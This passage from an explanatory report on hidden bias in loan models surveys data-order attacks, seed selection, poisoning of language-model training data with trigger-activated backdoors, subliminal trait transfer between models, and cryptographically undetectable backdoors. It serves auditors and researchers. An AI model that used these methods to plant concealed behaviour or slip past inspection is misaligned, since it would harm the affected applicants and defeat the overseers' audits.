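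An attacker who controls the order of the examples in every epoch may be able to do more. LeDoux's network learned to add numbers modulo 9,973 when the examples came in a fixed order, but not when they were reshuffled. LeDoux also found that sorting the examples by the answer prevented learning altogether. After 5,000 epochs, the network got only 0.02% of its own training examples right.

The order also influenced how the network solved the problem. Networks often do this kind of arithmetic by representing numbers as combinations of waves. LeDoux sorted the examples using a spacing of 99, and the strongest wave that emerged had frequency 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The same frequency was strongest with all six seeds he tried, although one of those networks never fully learned the task. No single example contains that frequency, so it must have come from the order.

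This result is weak evidence about loan models. LeDoux paid for the work himself and ran the reshuffled comparison with only one seed. He also points out that almost any fixed order of these numbers contains structure useful for modular addition, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same of loan records.

### The first examples or the last

The Cambridge post assumed that the first examples have the most influence, but the experiment with EqualOrder and AdvOrder suggests that later ones have more. Each record appears once per epoch, so a group that is scarce at the end must be more common earlier. AdvOrder put the leftover high-earning women first, which should have helped women if early examples mattered more, but it didn't.

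A further check by Ganesh and colleagues supports this. Batches from the end of a small-gap epoch had moved all their networks toward a small gap. When the researchers instead drew the batches at random from the same epoch, the networks converged on a common gap, but its size was unpredictable.

All those networks had already converged, whereas the Cambridge example concerns a new one. Early examples can permanently affect a new network, and Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to exploit one way this can happen. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every training example, no gradient flows through it, and it may never recover. They chose up to 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and placed them first, in an order meant to push units into this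 state.

After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% with 100 ordered images and 95.93% with none. The loss is small, and the evidence for it is weak because each condition was run only once, with one seed. The loss also did not grow steadily with the number of ordered images. Ordering 20 images lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, while ordering 50 lowered it by 0.26. The attacker in this experiment had full access to the model, and the researchers measured overall accuracy, not differences between groups.

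Shumailov and colleagues found a more lasting effect from tampering early in training. They attacked only the tenth epoch and shuffled properly from then on, but with one of their orders, accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100. That result concerns overall accuracy. The income experiments suggest that a gap between groups usually does not persist in the same way.

How much the order of examples affects a model depends largely on the learning rate. Take a model with one weight, where each example moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the example's own value. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.1, the last example contributes a tenth of the final weight, and one seen fifty steps earlier contributes $0.1 \times 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.0005. If $\eta$ is instead $1/k$ at step $k$, the final weight is exactly the average of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Real networks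 are more complicated, but lowering the learning rate toward the end of training reduces the influence of the last examples.

Large language models often train in roughly one pass over their data, so the result from small networks may not carry over to them. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report that early data can leave a lasting disadvantage in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models spent the first half of training on English, others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and all then trained mostly on English. The models that had not started with English ended with a substantially higher loss on English text. The English-first models had also seen more English in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

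A model's size may also affect how much the order matters. In the same researchers' experiments with small image networks, the widest networks ended up almost the same whatever data they had seen first. Their larger language models were still affected by the order, but those models also had more data to learn. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order with three orders based on linguistic properties of the text, and found that the differences in training stability were smaller in larger models.

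Other results suggest that position matters less, or matters differently. *Pythia* (2023) tested whether language models memorise more of the text they see late in training and found that order had little effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used altered examples to plant a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during fine-tuning. When these examples came at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. The attack worked best when they were spread throughout fine-tuning, rather than placed at the beginning or the end.

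None of these language-model tests measured a gap between groups. The evidence is fairly good that the last examples matter most for a small network trained for many epochs at a steady learning rate. But an auditor of a large language model has no good reason to check only one end of the training order.

### Training many models and keeping one

A developer can also get a chosen gap without touching the order at all. Suppose a recipe for a loan model produces gaps that average 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a bell-shaped distribution. The bank trains 50 models that differ only in their seeds, measures each one and releases the one with the smallest gap. The lowest of 50 draws from such a distribution lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected gap is

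$$6 - 2.25 \times 1.5 \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

A single run would have about a 1 in 85 chance of doing that well. Someone who wanted to disadvantage women could just as easily keep the model with the largest gap.

| Models trained | Expected smallest gap | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.9 |

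Trying more seeds brings quickly diminishing returns, and selection cannot produce much more bias than chance variation between runs allows. AdvOrder has no such limit, but it leaves behind an unusual data order. With seed selection, the chosen run used genuine records, a proper shuffle and an ordinary seed, and its record doesn't show the 49 other runs. Unless somebody fixed the seed in advance, an auditor cannot tell whether the developer got the result by luck in a single run or selected it from many.

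Selection may not require 50 training runs. Ganesh and colleagues compared the fairest of 50 separate networks with the fairest of the last 50 epochs of one network and found about equally small fairness gaps. Developers routinely save intermediate versions and choose among them, so some may be selecting on fairness without thinking of it as selection.

A developer could also select on two measures. Suppose an auditor will check only the gap between men and women, and the developer wants to disadvantage an ethnic minority. Of 50 models, about 25 will have a smaller gender gap than average, and the developer could choose the one among them with the largest ethnic gap. If the ethnic gap has the same average and spread as the gender gap but varies independently of it, the chosen model will have an ethnic gap of about 8.9 points, while the auditor will find a gender gap smaller than average.

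Choosing a seed is not necessarily dishonest. Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that a developer who wants the best possible model should optimise the seed like any other setting. If one of the 50 loan models really does treat women better, the bank should use it. But it would be misleading for the bank to present that model's result as typical of its method, because the expected gap for a model trained the same way with a new seed is still 6 points.

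Researchers can mislead one another in the same way. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) calls the practice "seed hacking" and simulates it with 500 training runs on CIFAR-10. In each simulated comparison, a researcher picks favourable seeds to make a new method look better than a baseline when there is no real difference. Without seed hacking, a standard statistical test should give a false positive in about 50 of 1,000 comparisons. With seed hacking, that test gave 141 to 191 false positives, and a simpler test gave 345 to 402. Researchers could also use seed hacking to claim a false improvement in fairness.

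### What fresh data would reveal

The bank's figure of 2.6 points comes from the same test it used to choose the model. The 50 models' scores differ partly because some models are fairer than others, and partly because of which applicants happened to be in the test. Picking the lowest score favors both models that are fairer and models that happened to do well on those applicants, but only the greater fairness will carry over to new applicants.

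A second test on new applicants from the same population can separate them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the 50 models' gaps on the first test and on the second. If the two tests have the same average and spread, the expected gap of the chosen model on the second test is

$$6 - \rho \times (6 - 2.6).$$

If $\rho$ is 1, the model scores 2.6 again and really is fairer. If $\rho$ is 0, its advantage was entirely luck and the expected gap returns to 6. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the expected gap is 4.3.

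A study of a different property suggests that real correlations can fall almost anywhere in this range. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined how often one can prove that no small change to an input will alter a network's decision. The researchers tested whether seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. The correlation was never below 0.966 on MNIST, but it fell as low as 0.311 on a data set called Mars Frost. The bank's chosen model would score about 2.7 on the second test if the bank's gaps behaved like the MNIST results, and about 4.9 if they behaved like the lowest Mars Frost correlation.

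The bank must not use the second test to choose again. If it retests its ten best models and reports the lowest score, that score will also be too low, though by less. A second test also doesn't reveal how many models the bank trained. But if the chosen model scores 2.6 on both tests, the bank's claim about that model is sound, regardless of how the bank found it.

### D-hacking

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call the general problem discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. It means searching through many models for one that looks fair on a particular sample but whose fairness does not extend to the people it will be used on. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Like p-hacking, d-hacking can happen by accident. Black, Gillis and Hall are concerned that American regulators and courts increasingly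 ask companies to measure disparities and look for less discriminatory models, without asking whether the measurements are stable.

They demonstrated this with mortgage records from Boston. They trained four kinds of model, each with a tool meant to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gap over all ten divisions with the gap on the division that made logistic regression look best, though it was the worst of the four on average.

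| Model | Average gap | Gap on the selected division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

On a German credit data set, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, this time narrowly, at 9.2%. On its best division of the data, its gap was 0.8%, compared with 3.6% for the next best model. A lender that wanted to use logistic regression could report only that division and claim to have chosen the fairest model.

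Dividing the data again is not quite the same as choosing a seed, because each new division changes both the training records and the people in the test. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from an easier test. The difference hardly matters to a regulator who sees only the 6.7%. A developer can also manipulate the measurement without changing the model. In an abstract listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, Simson and colleagues (2024) warn that different choices in evaluating one model can produce very different fairness scores, and that a dishonest developer could pick the most flattering score.

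Even a clean second test can mislead if it covers the wrong people. Black and colleagues also trained and tested models on mortgage applications from one part of Boston, then tested them on applications from another part. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. Its accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have thought the model worked better in the second area.

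## Biasing a model through which examples it is trained on

Reordering a bank's loan records or choosing a random seed doesn't change which records a model is trained on. But someone also chooses those records, and changing even one can alter the decision about an applicant unrelated to that record.

### One record more or less

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, trained a small network on American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which they used as a stand-in for creditworthiness. The network predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than that. They then removed the record of a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education who worked in the service industry, and trained the network again from the same starting weights. The new network made the opposite prediction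 about the woman. The change affected 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set.

They define the leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) that a person $x$ experiences as the largest change in the probability of any outcome $k$ that removing a single record $i$ can cause:

$$\mathrm{LUF}(h,S,x)=\max_{i,k}\bigl|\Pr[h_S(x)=k]-\Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x)=k]\bigr|.$$

Here $S$ is the training data, $S\setminus i$ is that data without record $i$, and $h_S$ is the model that the training procedure $h$ produces from $S$. The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. If the developer fixes those choices, every probability is 0 or 1, so a person's score is 1 if removing some record would flip their decision and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the share of people whose decision depends on somebody else's record.

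Finding the exact share of people whose decisions could be flipped by removing a single training record would require one training run for every record. Black and Fredrikson removed only 100 records, one at a time, so their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. At least one removal flipped the decision for about 7% of people in a German credit data set and about 10% in the census data. For a network that judges whether two photographs show the same person, the figure was about 77% from only 50 removals. However, that program also drew new pairs of faces during training, which adds instability. A larger data set did not reliably make models more stable. A network trained on 60,000 pictures of clothing was about as unstable as the German credit model, which had 800 training records.

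Part of this effect may come from data order, because removing a record also changes the batches. Black and Fredrikson found that changing the random seed flipped roughly as many predictions as leaving out a record. Linear models, which only add up a weighted contribution from each field, were much steadier on every task except face matching. The few predictions that flipped in linear models were mostly for people near the decision threshold, while in the flexible networks confident predictions flipped too.

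A developer who wants a different gap between groups therefore has more models to choose from. Leaving out one record at a time from 15,000 gives 15,000 slightly different training sets, and nobody is likely to question one deleted record. Working out afterwards which record made the difference takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) puts the number of training runs for $n$ records at $n+1$ if training is deterministic. If it is not, estimating a single record's effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the error takes four times as many.

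Differential privacy can limit the influence of any one record in advance. Its training methods add enough randomness to hide whether that record was in the data, and two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, set the strength of the guarantee. Black and Fredrikson prove that leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one record can change an applicant's chance of approval by at most about 10.5 percentage points. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.69, the bound is above 1 and is no longer a useful guarantee. The decision may still seem just as arbitrary to the applicant, because it depends less on a stranger's record but more on added noise.

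### True records that give a false picture

Most selection involves many records and no bad intent. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how selection bias can enter a language model's training text when developers sample, filter or clean it. In lending, much of the selection happens before anyone thinks of training a model, because a bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them.

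*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) analyses attempts to make a model fair using records of prejudiced decisions. Suppose a scoring system spreads both creditworthy men and creditworthy women evenly from 0 to 100. In the past, the bank lent to all of these men but only to the women who scored above 50. To give both groups equal opportunity, the developer sets a threshold for each so that 80% of its good borrowers in the records pass. The threshold is 20 for men, whose recorded scores run from 0 to 100, and 60 for women, whose recorded scores run from 50 to 100.

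The equal-opportunity gap on the training data is zero, but among new applicants, 80% of creditworthy men pass and only 40% of creditworthy women do. Every record is true, and an inspector who recomputed the gap from the data would confirm the developer's figure. The new threshold is too high because the data still leaves out the women the bank used to refuse.

Removing training records can also reduce a model's unfairness. *DIVINE* (2021) reports a test on COMPAS, a data set about American defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. Training records were ranked by how much they contributed to the model's unfairness, using influence functions. These estimate how a model would change without a given record, without retraining it. Dropping the top 10% cut measured unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%. Both figures come from the training data, so the benefit to new people could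 be smaller. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) also reports lower unfairness after removing records in this way.

Someone who wanted to widen the gap could presumably use the same ranking and delete records from the other end. The deletions would not have to be obvious. In one DIVINE test, women made up 45% of the training data and half of the first 5% of records removed, so removing those records would lower women's share only to 44.7%.

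### Choosing records so that the totals match

Suppose a bank has made 12,000 loans and a developer picks 1,200 of them for training. An auditor who receives the training set might compare it with the bank's full records one column at a time, checking the shares of women, part-time workers and borrowers who repaid.

| | All loans | Of these, repaid | Selected loans | Of these, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
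| Men, full-time | 6,000 | 80% | 600 | 450 (75%) |
| Men, part-time | 2,000 | 80% | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Women, full-time | 2,000 | 80% | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Women, part-time | 2,000 | 80% | 200 | 130 (65%) |
| *All men* | 8,000 | 80% | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| *All women* | 4,000 | 80% | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| *All full-time* | 8,000 | 80% | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| *All part-time* | 4,000 | 80% | 400 | 320 (80%) |

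The selected loans match the full records in every column and every pair of columns. Men and women repaid at the same rate, full-time and part-time workers repaid at the same rate, and the mix of contracts within each gender matches the full records. The selected loans differ from the full records only when gender, contract and repayment are considered together.

Suppose the bank trains a model that can learn a separate repayment rate for each kind of borrower, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%. The model approves everybody if it is trained on all the loans. If it is trained on the selected loans, it still approves every man but refuses every woman who works part-time, which is half of all women. The equal-opportunity gap is then 50 percentage points. A logistic regression that only adds a contribution for gender to a contribution for contract would miss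 this pattern, because it would find no difference by gender or by contract and predict 80% for everyone.

An auditor who thought to check part-time women would notice the problem. The repayment rate in a random sample of 200 borrowers would vary around 80% with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so 65% is more than five standard deviations away. But twenty yes-or-no columns form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations of all twenty, nearly all of which contain none of the 1,200 loans. Checking thousands of combinations also produces false alarms. A developer who shifts several small groups slightly may pass any test lenient enough for an unmanipulated sample to pass.

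Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, automated a similar trick for a different purpose. In their example, a dishonest lender publishes a sample of its past decisions as evidence that an unfair system is fair. A crude way to build the sample is to choose how many approved and refused men and women to include, then pick at random within those four groups. This can distort other columns, such as age or postcode, which an auditor who knows the population may notice.

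Their algorithm keeps the four chosen totals but picks records so that the sample as a whole stays as close as possible to the original data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total distance the records in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. This takes seconds for a few thousand records. In tests on COMPAS and the census income data, the lender could find samples that had a small gap in approval rates and were hard to distinguish from honest ones, even for a detector with its own independent sample of the population. Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on how well one standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, can detect the fraud, though a different test might do better.

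They used the algorithm to fake audit evidence, but a developer could also use it to choose training data. The selected data could make women look like worse borrowers while keeping ages and postcodes plausible. An auditor with the full records could still catch this version by comparing repayment rates by gender, because the developer has to change those rates to create the bias.

### Adding a few poisoned documents

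An outsider may be able to add to a developer's training data, especially when it is text from the public web, but usually can't delete any of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested how much an attacker would have to add. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, and used three random seeds for each configuration, making 72 models in all.

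With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. With 100, the attack failed. The poison made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Larger training sets therefore help attackers, because they offer more places to insert text while the amount needed stays about the same.

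The researchers then tested how the arrangement of poisoned examples affected the attack. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples within a batch from 10% to 50%, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. Again, the attack's success depended mostly on the total number of poisoned examples. Batches with a higher share of them made the attack somewhat less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data and these batches use up the examples in fewer steps. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on the arrangement, but the researchers had only three cases to compare, so they drew no general rule.

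In fine-tuning, where the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models go through.

None of these behaviours is a social bias, and the constant number probably does not carry over to a standing bias. No clean document contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poison. A lie about part-time women, on the other hand, competes with every genuine record of a part-time woman. If there are $n$ such records with a repayment rate of 80% and an attacker adds $m$ invented defaulters, the rate in the data becomes

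$$\frac{0.8\,n}{n+m}.$$

Reducing the rate to 70% takes $m = n/7$ invented records, where $n$ is the number of genuine ones, so the attacker needs 100 for a dataset of 700 but 10,000 for one of 70,000. A network won't match the rate in its data exactly, but the number of invented records needed still grows with the dataset, unlike the number needed to plant a trigger.

Biasing a model against something its training data rarely mention could take nearly as few poisoned examples as planting a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which as few as 100 poisoned examples during instruction tuning made a language model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. If the phrase were the name of a small ethnic group or political party, the model would be prejudiced whenever somebody mentioned it,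 even without a secret trigger.

Poisoning could also be feasible if its effect depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that text injected by third parties can get into pretraining data at a practical scale. It also warns that languages with little text online may be more exposed, because an attacker can supply a larger share of it. For a standing political slant, the share of poisoned text may matter more than the number of poisoned documents.

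### Data that carry a trait without showing it

A poisoned document contains the unwanted behaviour, so a reader who found it would see something odd. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data in which the trait does not appear, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before fine-tuning.

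Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting from the same network. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces, and when the student adjusts its weights to imitate those numbers, it also moves towards the preference. Schrodi and colleagues later traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect.

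Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how complex it can be. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1.

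The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Students trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers when tested with no prompt. Students trained with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT mentioned them in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in no more than 1.0% under Qwen's. An ordinary system prompt thus worked much like a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. An auditor who tested the model with a different prompt from the one used in training would probably have missed the preference.

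Newer experiments contradict some of these limits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with plain SGD. They also paired teachers and students that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained control students on numbers from unbiased models and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control.

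| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Pretraining on the same data in a different order greatly reduced the transfer, but some remained in every pairing. Even between Pythia and OLMo, which are separate model families, 14% of runs beat every control. The medians cover only the successful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller. Using a teacher from another family therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

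Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers themselves. They took lists from an unbiased model and replaced each number with a random one, drawn so that the overall frequencies matched those of the first numbers in the biased teacher's lists. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An inspector could count these frequencies but would need lists from an unbiased version of the same teacher to see anything unusual. Even then, an excess of certain numbers would not reveal that the bias concerned elephants. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions researchers who made some progress on that problem by using an automated search over prompts to recover a teacher's trait from its data.

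Other follow-ups suggest that more than a fondness for animals can pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and skills can transfer too. In its strongest letter-counting result, a student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data, though students never matched their teachers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes pick up a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's, so an auditor who knows the teacher's bias could test the student for the wrong one.

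There may be no text from the teacher to inspect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model scored the student's outputs, and the student trained only on those outputs. A hidden trait of the judge could still reach the student through the scores. A bank that used a biased model to grade its loan assistant's answers might pass on the bias in the same way. That is a guess, since none of these experiments measured a gap between groups of people.

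### What inspecting a data set can establish

Inspection works best when there is a complete record to compare the data with. If a bank keeps a ledger of all its loans, an inspector can check that every training record is genuine and that the training set contains either the whole ledger or a sample drawn by a rule the bank fixed beforehand. These checks rule out invented borrowers and the kind of selection shown in the table of 1,200 loans. The ledger still omits the women to whom the bank never lent. An inspector can sometimes find that a group is scarce or missing in the data, but only by looking outside the ledger, for instance at the applications the bank refused.

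Web text has no such record, and reading a random sample of it is unlikely to turn up a small number of poisoned documents. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, that is about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones, and would have to read about 430,000 for a 50% chance. Software can scan the whole collection and would easily flag random gibberish, but a slanted article about a political party would be harder to flag because it looks much like any other article.

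A scan for the unwanted behaviour can also fail because the data do not contain it, as in subliminal learning. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) teaches a model its responses to particular prompts without the prompts or the responses appearing in the training text. Filters based on a document's content cannot exclude attacks like these.

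Even if the data were perfect, the inspector could not settle the claim about the gap from them alone, because the order of the records and the random seed can still change how the model treats women. The inspector would also need proof that the developer trained the model on these data and nothing else.

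## Bias that appears only on secretly marked inputs

Even with that proof, the inspector could not rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some settings the bank has no practical way to tell whether its loan model contains one planted by Snoogle, the contractor that sells guaranteed approvals.

Security researchers had been planting backdoors and building detectors for years, each side improving on the other's latest method. A proof that a backdoor is undetectable settles that contest for the models it covers, because it applies to future detectors as well as existing ones. Its importance for hidden bias depends on which models it covers and on what an undetectable backdoor can do.

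### What makes a backdoor undetectable

The definition compares two ways of making a loan model. An honest training procedure, Train, takes the bank's data and returns a model $h$, which outputs +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A dishonest procedure, Backdoor, takes the same data and returns a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn an application $x$ into a slightly different one, $x'$, such that

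$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

The first condition limits the size of the change, measured for example by the number of entries that differ. The second requires the model's decision on the changed application to be the opposite of its decision on the original. Snoogle runs Backdoor, keeps the key and charges customers for running Activate. The key can turn a refusal into an approval or an approval into a refusal.

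Now take any program $A$ that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|,$$

the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such power. The definition has one version for programs with output access and a stricter one for programs with weight access.

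An undetectable backdoored model therefore looks like the product of one particular honest procedure, which may itself be unfair or easy to fool. This honest procedure differs considerably from one result to another. The proofs of computational undetectability are also conditional. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no program can solve efficiently.

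### With output access, any model can hide a backdoor

The first theorem uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model treats part of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the decision specified in the application. Otherwise it gives the same decision as the model without the backdoor.

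Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure and that an auditor who sees only the model's outputs cannot detect it. The two models give the same output on every application that lacks a valid signature, so the auditor would have to forge a signature to find a difference. The theorem's only assumption is that secure signatures exist, which much of the internet's security already depends on.

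The backdoor has two further strengths. An outsider who sees many altered applications still cannot produce a new one, and even someone with the full weights cannot find an application on which the backdoored and honest models differ. However, someone with the weights might notice that the network contains machinery for checking signatures, which a loan model does not need. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from auditors with weight access.

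Hiding bias this way also requires inputs with enough room for a signature. Snoogle's customers change only a few insignificant digits, which illustrates the idea but would not be secure. If the trigger were in the last two digits of the loan amount, an auditor could find it by trying all 100 endings on one refused application. About one ordinary application in 100 would also have a valid ending by chance, so the bank would see unexplained approvals in its own test data.

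A random guess at a signature of $n$ bits succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. The loan form with 10<sup>20</sup> possible applications has room for only about 66 bits, too few for widely used signatures, which take several hundred. The threat is more realistic for inputs full of unimportant detail, such as photographs, scanned documents or long letters. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers.

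### With weight access, the random numbers can be enough

For an auditor who sees everything in the model, the 2022 results are much narrower. The main one concerns a network with a single hidden layer, which makes its decision as follows:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Each cosine is a random feature of the application, computed from a list of numbers $g_i$ and a shift $b_i$ that the program draws at random before training. Training sets only the weights $w_i$, which determine how much each feature counts.

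An honest developer draws the entries of $g_i$ from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a hidden regularity tied to the key. Adding the key to an application turns every cosine into almost exactly its negative, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips, unless the sum was already too close to zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can tell the two kinds of network apart, even with the weights and training data, unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and are basing new encryption on them. A second construction, for a one-layer network with a more common kind of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph.

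In both cases the developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The bank could demand a mathematical proof of that and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also controlled the source of the random numbers. This goes beyond picking the most biased model from 50 seeds, because all 50 models come from the honest distribution. To plant the backdoor, the developer draws the random numbers from a different distribution, which no efficient test can distinguish from the honest one.

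The result has serious limits. Developers normally use random numbers only as a starting point and then train every layer, and nobody has shown that this backdoor would survive such training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The key is also easy to steal, because the backdoor is activated by adding the key to the application. Anyone who obtains one customer's application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

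Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more basic weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They measure a backdoor's strength by how much more the key holder can achieve than an efficient outsider who has the model but no key. For the cosine network, the strength is below 1, so an outsider can do better than the person who planted the backdoor. This is in tension with the original argument that the planted changes are far smaller than those that fool classifiers naturally.

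The proof of undetectability still stands, but a competent outsider could find anything Snoogle had to sell without its help. This helps the bank little, because the outsider's method must also work on the honest model. If it flipped decisions only in the backdoored model, it would reveal the backdoor, which the proof rules out. The no-trigger claim is therefore false even for the honest model.

### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated model

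Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024) later extended the guarantee to networks with many layers in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They used program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how it works. A firm might obfuscate a model for an innocent reason, such as protecting its trade secrets. The researchers show that a firm can also hide a backdoor in such a model, and that an auditor cannot detect it even with the architecture and all the weights. They extend the attack to language models as well, assuming suitable steganographic functions, which hide a message inside something that looks ordinary.

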